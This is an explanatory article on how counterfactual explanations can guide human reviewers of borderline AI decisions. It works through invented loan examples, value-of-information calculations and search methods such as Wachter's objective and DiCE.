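# Counterfactual explanations as a guide for human reviewers of borderline AI decisions

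## What is a borderline AI decision, and what is a reviewer told about it?

A borderline AI decision is one that the system came close to making the other way. Lenders, employers and hospitals use AI systems to sort cases into groups, such as loans to grant and loans to refuse, usually by giving each case a number and comparing it with a cut-off. When the number falls near the cut-off, an organisation can hand the case to a human reviewer, who makes the final decision. Reviewers often get little information beyond a confidence score, which is an estimate of how likely the system's answer is to be right. They learn from a low score that the case is doubtful, but not which entry in the file to look at.

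A counterfactual explanation describes how the input would have had to differ for the system to decide otherwise. If the system would have approved a loan without one missed payment, for example, a reviewer can check whether the applicant really missed it. Researchers developed these explanations mainly for the people affected by a decision. Whether they also make reviewers more accurate has to be tested in experiments.

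### From a file to a score, and from the score to a decision

In an invented example, a hospital clerk applies for a loan of £12,000. Her file shows a yearly income of £30,000, four years in the same job and one missed credit card payment. The lender runs the file through a classifier, a model fitted to past cases with known outcomes that assigns new cases to classes, here "will repay" and "will not repay". The classifier first computes a score, which here estimates the probability that she will repay. Her score is 0.46. The lender approves applications that score 0.50 or more, so the system refuses hers.

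The 0.50 is the decision threshold, the score at which the decision changes, and the lender chooses it. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) stresses the difference between a model's prediction and the decision a system makes with it. A lender may grant credit to somebody with a fairly high probability of default if the interest rate is high enough, and a system may first combine the probability with costs and benefits into an expected profit. The clerk's case is borderline because her score of 0.46 is close to the lender's threshold. At a lender with a threshold of 0.30, the same score would be a comfortable approval.

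The confidence score comes from the same number. If the probability of repayment is 0.46, the system's answer is "will not repay", with a confidence of 0.54. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, defined confidence this way, as the predicted probability of the most likely outcome. They showed it to participants as the number of times out of 10 that the model is right on people like this one. The clerk would see 5 out of 10, after rounding.

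Such a figure is useful only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that of 100 applicants with a score of 0.46, about 46 should repay. Zhang and colleagues found that their own models' scores matched outcomes very closely, but they note that some models give probabilities far from the true ones. Calibration is harder for a lender to check. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) point out in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* that, in real use, people see the outcome only of the option they chose. A refused applicant never gets the chance to repay, so unless reviewers overturn some refusals, the lender has almost no evidence of how good its scores are just below the threshold.

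Even a perfectly calibrated score gives only the repayment rate for a group. If the lender refuses all 100 applicants who score 0.46, about 46 of them would have repaid, and they have the same score as the other 54.

### Why these cases go to a person

Machine learning researchers call this hand-over the "reject option". Here "reject" means that the model gives no answer, not that a loan is refused. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), traces the work back to 1970. In a simple version, the organisation sets a second threshold, and the model answers only when its confidence score reaches it. With that threshold at 0.60, every application with a repayment score between 0.40 and 0.60 goes to a reviewer, including the clerk's.

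Hendrickx and colleagues list two benefits for an organisation, which are that the model makes fewer mistakes on the cases it keeps and that people spend their time on a small number of files. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes a trade-off between the error rate and the share of cases that the model passes on. A stricter threshold leaves fewer errors among the automatic decisions but sends more cases to reviewers. The rule also doesn't guarantee that reviewers will do better than the model on the cases they receive. In these cases some of the recorded facts favour each outcome, and reviewers mostly see the same facts as the model.

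### Two applications with the same score

Suppose the owner of a small fishing boat also applies, and his application also scores 0.46. The two applications can be borderline for quite different reasons.

The clerk's case is ambiguous because the lender's past data contain many applicants like her, and roughly half of them repaid. Hendrickx and colleagues give two explanations for this kind of ambiguity. The classes may really overlap, perhaps because the data lack the features that would separate them, such as whether somebody else in the household pays half the rent. Or the model may have the wrong form, such as a straight line where the true boundary is curved. More data of the same kind would fix neither problem.

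The boat owner's case is novel because he earns most of his income in three months of the year, and almost nobody in the past data does. The model has to extrapolate, so its score of 0.46 is unreliable. It could as easily have given him 0.90, and he would then never have reached the queue. For such cases, Hendrickx and colleagues describe a separate filter that compares each file with the training data before it reaches the model.

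A clerical error can also produce a 0.46. If the missed payment belongs to another customer with the clerk's name, the model worked correctly but the file it used was wrong.

Reviewers who see only the score cannot tell these situations apart, though they need to handle each one differently. One additional or corrected fact might settle the clerk's case, but reviewers would do better to ignore the boat owner's score and judge that application from scratch.

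### Counterfactual explanations

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) introduced counterfactual explanations to machine learning as a general method. Its example is also a loan. The lender refused the applicant because their annual income was £30,000, and would have offered the loan if it had been £45,000. The paper defines a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the system returned a certain score because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned a different score if those variables had had other values and everything else had stayed the same. The change that the explanation names is the reversing change, and ideally it is as small as possible.

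The clerk might read a counterfactual explanation such as "The system would have approved the loan if the file had shown no missed payment." Anyone with access to the system can test this by deleting the missed payment and running the model again. The reversing change is valid if the new score is 0.50 or more. More than one change can be valid. For example, requesting £10,000 instead of £12,000 might also have been enough.

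This form of explanation comes from philosophers' work on knowledge, where a reason for a belief is something the person would not hold the belief without. Wachter and colleagues stress that such a statement describes the belief and need not match reality. Their example is a person who trusts people born under Capricorn. "Had he been born in June, she would not have trusted him" correctly explains her trust but is no evidence about his character. Similarly, a valid reversing change is a fact about the lender's system. The system approves at £45,000, but this does not show that a higher income would make this applicant repay.

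There is a small dispute about who introduced counterfactual explanations. Wachter and colleagues name a 2014 paper by Martens and Provost as the closest earlier work in machine learning. Martens and Provost explained text classifiers by finding words whose removal changes the class, and Wachter and colleagues thought the method did not extend easily beyond documents. Fernández-Loría and colleagues, who include Provost, call this a misreading and date the idea to the 2014 paper, though they concede that the paper did not make the method's generality clear.

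Wachter and colleagues wrote for the person affected by a decision, with European data protection law in mind. They wanted to help that person understand the decision, contest it, and learn what to change to get a better result next time. An applicant can treat the £45,000 as a target, while a reviewer can use the same statement to find an entry that may be wrong or out of date. A good explanation for one of them can therefore be a poor one for the other. For example, the clerk can do nothing about a payment she missed last year, but a reviewer can ask the card company about it. Wachter and colleagues come close to this use when they remark that an explanation lets the affected person make a "guided audit" of the data and look for inaccuracies.

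Feature attribution, a more familiar kind of explanation, scores how much each input contributed to the decision. In an example from Fernández-Loría and colleagues, annual income and loan amount have the highest scores in a refusal of credit, but the reader cannot tell from the scores whether changing one or both would have led to an approval.

### What experiments measure

Studies of explanations measure at least four things, and readers easily take a result on one of them for a result on another.

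Satisfaction and trust are attitudes, usually measured with rating scales, and are poor evidence of what people do. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when they should. They concluded that trust ratings do not show this, since a person can trust a system greatly just because it agrees with them. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) add that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for following advice, since time pressure or low self-confidence can instead determine whether people follow it.

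Being able to predict a model's decisions is a kind of understanding. Researchers can test it by showing people a new case and asking what the model will decide. Zhang and colleagues consider a related skill, knowing where the model is likely to go wrong, a key to good joint decisions. Someone may be good at predicting the model's decisions but bad at recognizing where it is likely to make mistakes.

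Reliance describes how people act on a system's answer. Overreliance means accepting the answer when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance more strictly, as the probability that people choose the AI's answer when their own answer differs. Under this definition, a reviewer who would have refused the clerk anyway has agreed with the system without relying on it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) makes the same distinction. To measure reliance this way, an experimenter has to ask participants for a decision before showing them the AI's answer, as 20 of the 22 experiments reviewed by Raees and Papangelis did. Schoeffer and colleagues note that many real workplaces do not collect this first decision. Those organisations can measure only how often their reviewers agree with the system.

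Reviewer accuracy is the share of cases in which the final decision is correct. It can move in the opposite direction from agreement. Imagine 100 applications from the band between 0.40 and 0.60. If the scores have good calibration and spread evenly over the band, the system's answer is right in about 55 of them. The lender then gives its reviewers a new and more persuasive display (the figures are invented):

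| | Right answers accepted | Right answers overruled | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers overruled | Agreement with the AI | Reviewer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old display | 40 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 60% | 65% |
| New display | 50 | 5 | 40 | 5 | 90% | 55% |

Agreement rises by 30 percentage points and accuracy falls by 10, to the level the system would have reached without reviewers. The lender could truthfully announce that underreliance has dropped by two thirds. Schoeffer and colleagues give the arithmetic behind this. Accuracy counts the right answers that reviewers accept and the wrong ones they overrule, while agreement counts every answer they accept, right or wrong. In their example, the AI is right in 70% of cases and people follow it in 70% of cases, but final accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 100%, depending on which answers people follow.

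Jakubik and colleagues found a mild version of this in a pilot experiment with 121 lay people. Each participant decided on 12 loan applications with help from an AI that was wrong on four of them. Participants who saw only the AI's recommendation accepted 62.0% of the wrong ones, while those who also saw the expected financial outcome of each option accepted 70.9%. Accuracy was about 66% in both groups because the second group also accepted more of the right recommendations, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference in overreliance. With so few participants, that difference could be due to chance, and expected outcomes are not counterfactual explanations.

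More agreement with the AI can also raise accuracy without reviewers getting better at spotting errors. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate the effect for people who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones and so accept both at the same rate. If the AI is right 70% of the time, raising agreement from 50% to 90% lifts expected accuracy from 50% to 66%, because the AI is right more than half the time. Near the threshold, it is right only slightly more than half the time, so the gain is small. By the same formula, reviewers who blindly accepted answers on the 100 applications above would go from 51% to 54% accuracy as their agreement rose from 60% to 90%. Any larger gain on borderline cases has to come from reviewers telling right answers from wrong ones.

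## How does a reversing change tell a reviewer what to check?

One way to tell right answers from wrong ones is to find information the model lacked, such as that an entry in the file is false. Many entries could be false without affecting the decision. A reversing change identifies one that does affect it, so the reviewer can check that entry first.

For the clerk's loan application, the process has five steps:

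1. The model gives the application a score of 0.46, and the lender's rule sends it to a reviewer.
2. The reviewer reads that the system would have approved the loan without the missed payment.
3. The reviewer turns this into a question, which is whether the clerk really missed the payment.
4. The reviewer phones the card company.
5. If the payment arrived on time, the reviewer corrects the file, runs the model again and approves the loan. If the clerk did miss it, the refusal stands.

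The reviewer learns from the explanation that an error in the entry could change the decision, but the entry is no more likely to be false. If 8% of such entries are false, the chance that this one is false is still 8% after the reviewer reads the explanation. The reviewer needs to run the model again with the corrected entry because the truth may differ from the change in the explanation. For example, the card company might say that the payment was ten days late rather than missed, and the model may treat the two differently.

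Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, designed a system to help anti-money-laundering teams at banks decide which automatic alerts to investigate. A language model recommends dismissing, monitoring or escalating each alert. It also proposes small changes to the facts that might alter the recommendation, such as removing a link to a risky counterparty. The system keeps a change only if a separate set of rules or a small scoring model also gives a different result. It then lists the changes it kept, the facts that are still unknown and suggested next steps. The system found such a change for 58% of alerts, and Torres and colleagues argue that investigators want this kind of information when they choose what to look into further. That is plausible, but their tests used synthetic alerts and measured the system's output, not investigators' decisions.

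### What to ask about the change

Depending on which fact the change alters, a reviewer may need to check whether the entry is correct, whether the fact should count, or whether the model's rule is sound for this applicant. Wachter and colleagues list similar grounds for contesting a decision: inaccurate data, problematic inferences and other flaws in the algorithm's reasoning.

In the clerk's case, the reviewer can check whether the missed payment was recorded correctly. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) give a similar example, in which a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because her debt-to-income ratio is too high. The ratio might be wrong because of a clerical error, a faulty formula or old data. If the bank tells her that it would have approved a ratio below a certain level, and she calculates that hers is already below it, she has found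 the mistake.

Sometimes the entry is correct but the fact should not count. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, an employer's system rejects Kenji but would have accepted him if he had one more year of experience or if he were white. The reviewer needs to check whether the employer may use Kenji's race, not whether it was recorded correctly. Huang and Grote argue that he can challenge the decision on this ground even if the system treats the extra year of experience as the smaller change. A reviewer who saw only the smallest change would then miss the discrimination. A similar but milder question could arise in the clerk's case if she missed her payment while in hospital and the lender's policy excuses payments missed for that reason.

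The rule itself may also be unsound for a particular person. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts chronic fatigue for Yaojun, who is vegan, but would not have predicted it if he ate meat. The rule is reasonable for most people because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause excess iron, so the rule does not apply to him. The entry is correct and diet is a legitimate factor, but the prediction is probably wrong. To see this, a reviewer has to know about iron, anaemia and thalassemia, which the explanation does not cover. Reviewing the boat owner's application takes less expertise. If the system would have approved his loan had he earned £1,500 in December, a reviewer who knows that his boat stays in harbour all winter can see that the model wrongly treated a normal seasonal drop as a loss of income.

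### Doubts that a check cannot remove

A borderline decision can be doubtful because a fact is wrong or missing, because the organisation's rule is unclear, or because the outcome depends on chance. Checking facts helps only in the first case.

Suppose the lender's policy excuses payments that a customer missed "through illness", and the clerk missed hers while caring for her sick mother. Two reviewers could agree on every fact and still disagree about the loan. Checking more facts would not help them, because somebody with the authority to interpret the policy has to decide whether "illness" includes a relative's.

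Even when the facts are right and the policy is clear, the outcome depends partly on chance. Some applicants with correct files and a score of 0.46 will lose their jobs next year, and the reviewer cannot identify them from any record that exists today.

A reviewer can use a reversing change to spot a missing fact only if the model has an input for that fact. For example, the change may involve an empty field, such as a second income that the applicant forgot to enter. But if the form has no question about who else pays the rent, the reviewer won't learn from a counterfactual explanation that they need to find out.

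A bus driver has the same confidence score as the clerk, 0.46, but the change that would reverse his refusal gives the reviewer nothing to check. He has never missed a payment, and his employer has confirmed his salary and start date. The only single change that would reverse the refusal is four more years in the job. The lender has good reason to count time in a job, and the reviewer already knows the entry is right. The reviewer should therefore decide without delay, and without the phone call that the clerk's file warrants.

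### What a check is worth

The value of the phone call depends on how the model works and how much mistakes cost. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the lender uses logistic regression, a common model that assigns points to each fact, adds them up and converts the total into a probability. The total is the log-odds of repayment, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance that the applicant repays to the chance that she does not. The clerk's score of 0.46 corresponds to a total of ln(0.46/0.54), or −0.16. Approval requires a score of 0.50, which corresponds to a total of 0, so she is 0.16 short.

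Each missed payment subtracts 0.50 from the total, and each extra £1,000 of yearly income adds 0.04. Without the missed payment, the clerk's total would be 0.34 and her score 0.58. With £4,000 more income, her total would be 0 and her score exactly 0.50, which is just enough. Both changes are therefore valid.

The lender also has to put a price on its mistakes. Let cFP be the cost of a wrong approval (a false positive) and cFN the cost of a wrong refusal (a false negative). If p is the probability that the applicant repays, approving her costs (1 − p) × cFP on average and refusing her costs p × cFN. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule, which is to choose the decision with the lowest expected cost. The two expected costs are equal when p equals

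t = cFP / (cFP + cFN),

so this is where the lender should put its decision threshold. If each mistake costs £5,000, t is 0.50. A lender that lost £8,000 on a bad loan and only £2,000 on a good customer it turned away should set its threshold at 0.80.

Now suppose that a check exposes an error and that the corrected file gives a probability p′ above t. The lender switches from refusal to approval. It avoids an expected cost of p′ × cFN and takes on an expected cost of (1 − p′) × cFP, so it gains

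p′ × cFN − (1 − p′) × cFP = (p′ − t) × (cFP + cFN).

It makes this gain only if the entry is wrong. If q is the chance of that and k is the cost of checking, then

value of the check = q × (p′ − t) × (cFP + cFN) − k.

If the entry turns out to be right, the refusal stands and the lender gains nothing from spending k. If the system approved the loan, the concern is an error that makes the applicant look more creditworthy than they are, so (t − p′) replaces (p′ − t).

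The table applies the formula to the clerk's file, leaving out the cost of checking.

| Possible error | Corrected score | Gain from switching | Chance of the error | Value before costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment is false | 0.58 | £842 | 8% | £67 |
| Income is £4,000 too low | 0.50 | £0 | 3% | £0 |
| Income is £5,000 too low | 0.51 | £100 | 3% | £3 |
| Income is £25,000 too low | 0.70 | £1,985 | 3% | £60 |

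If the phone call costs £20 in reviewer time, its net value is about £47, so it is worth making. For the bus driver, q is zero, so any money spent checking his start date is wasted.

### Why the smallest change may not be the best one to check

An extra £4,000 of income moves the model's total by 0.16 points, less than the 0.50 for a missed payment. But finding out that the clerk earns £4,000 more than her file says would be worth nothing, because it would bring her score to exactly 0.50, where the lender expects to lose the same amount whether it approves or refuses.

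An error does the least harm when the corrected score is just past the threshold, which is where a program that looks for the smallest reversing change tends to stop. The formula depends on the corrected score, not the original one, so a large error can be worth looking for even when it is no more likely than a small one. In the table, errors of £5,000 and £25,000 are equally likely, but looking for the larger one is worth about 20 times as much.

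The smallest change can still lead the reviewer to the right document. A reviewer who reads that £4,000 more income would have been enough might ask the clerk for her payslips, which would reveal an error of any size. If the only possible errors are £5,000 and £25,000, and at most one is present, the request is worth about £63 before costs. An email costs £5, so the net value is £58, more than that of the phone call about the missed payment. The lender should therefore value a check by all the errors it could reveal, not only by the change in the explanation.

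Reviewers could see more of this if they had a graph of the score for a range of incomes. *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2023) presents graphs that vary one feature and show how the model's confidence responds. They were designed to explain, for example, why a model is 70% confident and not 40%, and the method looks for changes that alter the confidence without reversing the prediction. If a graph for the clerk extended past the threshold, it would show that an extra £4,000 barely changes her case and an extra £25,000 changes it a lot.

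### The same idea in decision theory

The formula is a simple case of the value of information, which in decision theory is the most someone should pay to learn a fact before making a choice. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (2013) derive the same threshold for medical diagnosis in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, first presented in 1991. They use the harm of treating a healthy patient and the benefit of treating a sick one in place of the lender's two costs. They compare the expected result of acting after a test with that of acting at once, then subtract the cost of the test. If every possible result leaves the probability on the same side of the threshold, the test is worth nothing, even if a doctor would learn a lot from it.

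*Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution* (2026) argues from the same principle that a system choosing between routes can act before it has worked out every detail of its situation, as long as the remaining details could not change its choice. Likewise, a reviewer can approve or refuse a loan with several entries still unconfirmed if those entries could not change the decision.

There is also a limit to what checking can be worth. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026), which is about when to stop reading through a large collection of documents, notes that stopping is certainly right once even perfect information would be worth less than it costs. For the clerk, perfect information would mean knowing whether she will repay. Refusing her has an expected cost of £2,300 (0.46 × £5,000), and perfect information would remove all of it. The call to the card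 company is worth £67 before costs, about 3% of that. Other checks would recover a little more, but if most files are accurate, most of the £2,300 comes from chance.

A different measure, the "same-decision probability", gives only the chance that further observations would leave a decision unchanged. Chen, Choi and Darwiche (2014) use it to judge when to stop gathering information and what to observe next. For the call about the missed payment, this probability is 92%. *Same-Decision Probability* (Renooij, 2018) examines how the measure changes with the decision threshold. If the lender raised its threshold to 0.60, the corrected score of 0.58 would no longer reverse the decision, and the probability would rise to 100%.

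This measure is easy to explain to a reviewer, but it ignores the value of a reversal. Considered separately, the £5,000 and £25,000 errors both give 97%. A criterion in Chen and colleagues' *Value of Information Based on Decision Robustness* partly separates them, because it favours information that leads to decisions unlikely to change again. One more correction could easily reverse an approval at 0.51, but probably not one at 0.70.

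### What the formula assumes

The formula needs good calibration mainly at the corrected score. If applicants with a score of 0.58 really repay 50% of the time, the call about the missed payment is worth nothing. The lender can check this because it grants loans at 0.58 and sees how many people repay them. It has less evidence about approvals that a check would turn into refusals, because their corrected scores fall below the threshold, where it rarely lends.

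The lender also needs an error rate for each kind of entry, and these rates are harder to find than scores. The lender could get them by auditing randomly chosen files. If the error rate were 2% instead of 8%, the value of the phone call would fall from £67 to £17, which is less than the £20 it costs.

The check also has to be accurate. If the card company answers from the same faulty record it sent the lender, the reviewer will confirm the mistake. The model also has to treat the corrected file like any other file with those entries, even though how an error arose can be informative. For example, an applicant who inflated her income may be a worse risk than one who honestly reported the lower figure.

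Assuming that facts vary independently can cause larger mistakes. For example, an applicant might have a score of 0.35 and two missed payments, each reported by a different card company. Removing one payment raises her score to 0.47, and removing both raises it to 0.59. By the formula, checking only one payment is worth nothing, but checking both may be worth something, depending on how the errors arise. If each payment has a separate 8% chance of being false, both are false only 0.64% of the time, and checking the pair is worth £6. But if there is an 8% chance that a credit bureau merged her records with those of someone with the same name, both are false 8% of the time, and checking the pair is worth £75. Reviewers would not see her file under a rule that sends them only scores between 0.40 and 0.60.

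Heckerman and colleagues describe this weakness in methods that value one test at a time. The number of possible test sequences grows exponentially, so considering them all is impractical. As a compromise, they rank the tests by individual value, then calculate the value of the best two together, the best three, and so on. Their basic calculation assumes that the tests are independent once the patient's true condition is fixed, but they also show how to treat a group of related tests as one. For the applicant with two missed payments, the reviewer would check both at once by asking the credit bureau whether it has mixed up two people.

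The assumption that inputs change independently causes less trouble for a reviewer than for an applicant who wants to improve her chances. If the applicant takes a better-paid job, her income rises but her time in the job falls to zero, which may lower her score. If she was already earning the higher salary, the reviewer corrects only her recorded income.

### Choosing which fact to find out next

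Machine learning researchers study a closely related problem called "active feature acquisition". *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies* (Aronsson, Rahbar and Chehreghani, 2025) describes it as deciding, separately for each case, which facts to obtain and when to stop and predict. For example, a doctor who orders blood tests one at a time must decide after each result whether to order another. At each step, the method compares the expected result of stopping now with the expected result of obtaining one more fact, minus its cost. If the method looks only one step ahead, this comparison is the same as the formula for a check.

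Looking further ahead can reveal that a seemingly worthless fact is useful. Aronsson and colleagues give the example of a feature that only indicates which of many other features matters in a given case. It does not improve the prediction by itself, but it removes the need to acquire all the others. For a reviewer, the name of the software that produced a payslip might be such a feature if one program is known to leave out overtime.

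The main difference is that most of this research starts with unknown facts, while a reviewer starts with a complete file in which a few entries may be false. The reviewer's task requires a model of how records go wrong. The usual training data don't show this, since these methods typically learn from cases with every feature filled in. Much of the research is also meant to improve predictions, but *Acquisition Conditioned Oracle for Nongreedy Active Feature Acquisition* (2023) extends its method to choosing facts that lead to better decisions, which is closer to what a lender needs.

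### Is it better to check the whole file?

Huang and Grote doubt that counterfactual explanations are a good way to find errors in records. They argue that such errors tend to be random, so nobody can ensure that the explanation Aisha receives is the one that exposes the mistake in her record. Asking her to confirm everything the bank has on file would be easier and more reliable.

They are right about a single explanation. If the clerk's reviewer sees only the £4,000 of extra income, he or she may not notice the wrongly recorded missed payment. But the argument is weaker against a complete list of reversing changes. Suppose a file has 12 entries and the reviewer knows that a plausible error in only two of them could reverse the decision. Even if errors are scattered at random over all 12, checking those two catches any that could reverse the decision on its own. The reviewer can still miss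 errors that reverse it only in combination, and 12 entries form 66 pairs.

The size of the record also matters. Wachter and colleagues worry that people might have to look through tens of thousands of items if nobody tells them which ones affected the decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a credit-scoring case, the EU's Court of Justice said that it could be appropriate to tell people how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result. Huang and Grote's proposal is easy to carry out and probably better for a loan form with 12 entries, but it is hardly practical for years of bank transactions, where somebody has to choose where to look.

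Asking applicants to confirm their own files has another weakness for a reviewer. The clerk will report that a missed payment is not hers, but an applicant whose file overstates his income has no reason to mention it. This does not matter for the people Huang and Grote are concerned with, who are contesting unfavourable decisions. But a lender's reviewers also have to catch wrong approvals, which requires evidence from someone other than the applicant.

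## How does a program find the smallest reversing change?

The reversing changes in the clerk's case are easy to calculate because the lender's model only adds up points. In a neural network, the inputs interact in ways that nobody can work out by hand. A program can still find reversing changes by altering the file, running the model again and checking the result. It may have to repeat this thousands of times, which a lender that owns the model can easily do.

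The "smallest" change can be the one that keeps the altered file closest to the original or the one that alters the fewest entries. *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) calls the first property proximity and the second sparsity. The two can conflict. For example, the lender would approve the clerk's loan if she earned £1,500 more, had one more year in her job and asked for £750 less. Each change is modest, but a reviewer would have to look at three entries instead of one.

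### Balancing the decision against the distance

Wachter and colleagues turn the search into a minimisation problem:

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original file, x′ is the altered file, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered file and y′ is the target output. The squared term grows as the output moves away from the target, and the distance d(x, x′) grows as the altered file moves away from the original. The weight λ sets how much a missed target matters compared with distance. Le and colleagues explain that a low λ gives a file close to the original whose output may be far from the target, while a high λ gives an output close to the target.

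Maximising over λ makes the penalty for even a small miss unacceptably large. In practice, Wachter and colleagues solve the problem for one value of λ, then keep raising λ and solving it again until the output is close enough to the target.

Suppose the program may change only the clerk's income, and a rise of £10,000 counts as a distance of 1. Her total is −0.16, the target is 0 and each extra £1,000 adds 0.04. For a rise of r thousand pounds, the program minimises λ(0.04r − 0.16)² + r/10. Once λ is above about 8, the solution is r = 4 − 31.25/λ:

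| λ | Rise in income |
|---|---|
| 10 | £875 |
| 100 | £3,688 |
| 1,000 | £3,969 |

The rise approaches £4,000 but never reaches it, so the lender would still refuse the altered application. The program therefore has to run the model on its final answer and, if necessary, increase the change slightly until the decision reverses.

For a neural network, the program usually uses gradient descent. It calculates which small adjustment to the file reduces the sum fastest, makes that adjustment and repeats. The program can stop at a file that no small adjustment improves, even though a quite different file would be better. Wachter and colleagues start from several random files and keep the best result, which makes finding the smallest change more likely but does not guarantee it.

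The program also needs limits on which values are possible. If the number of missed payments can take any value, and each missed payment counts as a distance of 1, the smallest change that reverses the clerk's refusal is to remove 0.32 of a missed payment. Wachter and colleagues had the same problem with data on law students that recorded race as 0 or 1. Their program proposed races of 0.3 and −0.4. They fixed this by running the search once with race set to 0 and once with it set to 1, then keeping the closer answer.

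### How the distance measure decides which fact comes first

To compare pounds with payments, Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the median absolute deviation, or MAD, a measure of how much an entry typically varies. Imagine five applicants with incomes of £20,000, £24,000, £30,000, £40,000 and £90,000. The median is £30,000. The five incomes differ from it by £10,000, £6,000, £0, £10,000 and £60,000, and the median of those differences is £10,000, which is the MAD. The highest earner hardly affects it. The distance between two files is the sum of these scaled changes:

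d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where k runs over the entries. Adding up absolute changes, rather than squared ones, tends to concentrate the change in a few entries.

If income has a spread of £10,000 and missed payments have a spread of 1, the clerk's £4,000 rise counts as 0.4 and her missed payment counts as 1, so the program lists income first. At a lender whose applicants have more similar incomes, with a spread of £3,000, the same rise would count as 1.33 and the missed payment would come first, even though the clerk's file and the model's rule would be the same.

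Wachter and colleagues saw this effect in the law school data. Their neural network predicted students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. One student had a grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39, and the program looked for a change that would bring the prediction down to average. With plain squared distances, it cut the grade average to 1.5 and lowered the exam score only to 38.4. With the MAD, it kept the grade average at 3.1 and cut the exam score to 34.

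In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) object that such scaling is somewhat arbitrary. A year in a job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in a competitor's, so the two lenders could give the same applicant different explanations. Barocas and his colleagues would prefer a distance based on how much money, effort or time a change requires from the applicant.

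A reviewer looking for errors needs yet another distance measure. Wachter and colleagues defend theirs for this purpose by arguing that it is sensible to assume errors are independent and follow a Laplace distribution, in which larger errors are steadily less likely. Under these assumptions, the nearest reversing change is also the most likely set of errors that would reverse the decision. The weak point is the use of the MAD as the scale, because it measures how much applicants differ, which has little to do with how often somebody mistypes an income or records a payment under the wrong name.

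A lender with audit data could use the error rates directly, for example by defining the distance of a change as −ln(q), where q is the chance of that error. With the 8% and 3% used earlier for the clerk's file, the missed payment has a distance of 2.5 and the £4,000 of income 3.5. The missed payment now comes first because it is the more likely error, but which check is most valuable also depends on the corrected score.

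### Exact answers for simple models

Russell (2019), in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations*, points out that Wachter's objective becomes unstable when λ is large, because the good solutions then lie in a deep, narrow valley around the decision boundary. He instead minimises the distance directly, on condition that the decision changes. For a linear model like the lender's, which adds up weighted inputs, standard integer programming software can solve this problem exactly, so the resulting change is guaranteed to be the smallest by the chosen distance measure.

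Russell's main difficulty was entries that mix numbers and codes. In a dataset from the credit-scoring company FICO, "months since most recent delinquency" may be a number of months or a code such as −9, which means that no credit bureau record exists. Russell represents each code with a switch that is either on or off, and constrains each entry to have either a single code or an ordinary number. The MAD is always zero for an entry with two possible values, so Russell uses a rescaled standard deviation for the switches instead.

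The model classified one applicant as a bad risk. It would have classified the same applicant as a good risk if the external risk estimate had been 72 rather than −9, with nothing else in the file changed. The −9 indicates a missing record, so a reviewer who read this explanation would know to obtain that record.

To get more explanations, Russell's program forbids the changes it has already used and solves the problem again. The early explanations are short, but later ones become unwieldy, and one changes 13 entries. The method also works only for linear models.

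### Several changes at once

Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced DiCE, which searches for several changes together and also works for neural networks. It minimises a sum with three parts:

average penalty for not reversing the decision + λ₁ × average distance from the original − λ₂ × diversity

The penalty falls to zero once an altered file is safely past the threshold. If the program aimed for a score of 1, it would keep raising an applicant's income long after the lender would approve the loan. The program measures diversity as the determinant of a matrix of similarities between the altered files. For two files a distance D apart, this equals 1 − 1/(1 + D)², apart from a tiny adjustment. Identical files score 0, files 1 apart score 0.75 and files 3 apart score 0.94, so separating two similar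 files raises the score much more than separating two that already differ. After the search, an optional step undoes small numerical changes as long as the decision stays reversed.

Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on four datasets about income, loans, credit risk and bail, using 500 cases from each and asking for up to ten changes per case. Nearly all of DiCE's changes were valid and distinct, while simpler methods often returned duplicates or failures when asked for many changes. However, more diverse changes were further from the original case.

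A loan example from Mothilal and colleagues shows how a diverse set can still be of little use to a reviewer. The model predicted that an applicant with an income of $69,996 would default. Each of the four alternatives changes three to six entries, and all four raise the applicant's loan grade from D to A or B. The lender, LendingClub, assigns that grade itself, so no payslip or bank statement could show that it was wrong. But DiCE lets users choose which entries may vary and within what range, so a lender could exclude the grade.

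DiCE also needs the model's gradients, which outsiders rarely have. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) describes another program, CFNOW, which first finds any change that reverses the decision and then improves it. CFNOW handles images and text as well as tables.

### Changing one fact at a time

For a loan file with a dozen entries, a reviewer can often manage with a much simpler search:

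1. List the entries that somebody could verify, with a range of plausible true values for each.
2. Change one entry, leave the others alone and run the model.
3. Repeat this across the whole range and record every point where the decision reverses.
4. Restore the entry and move on to the next.

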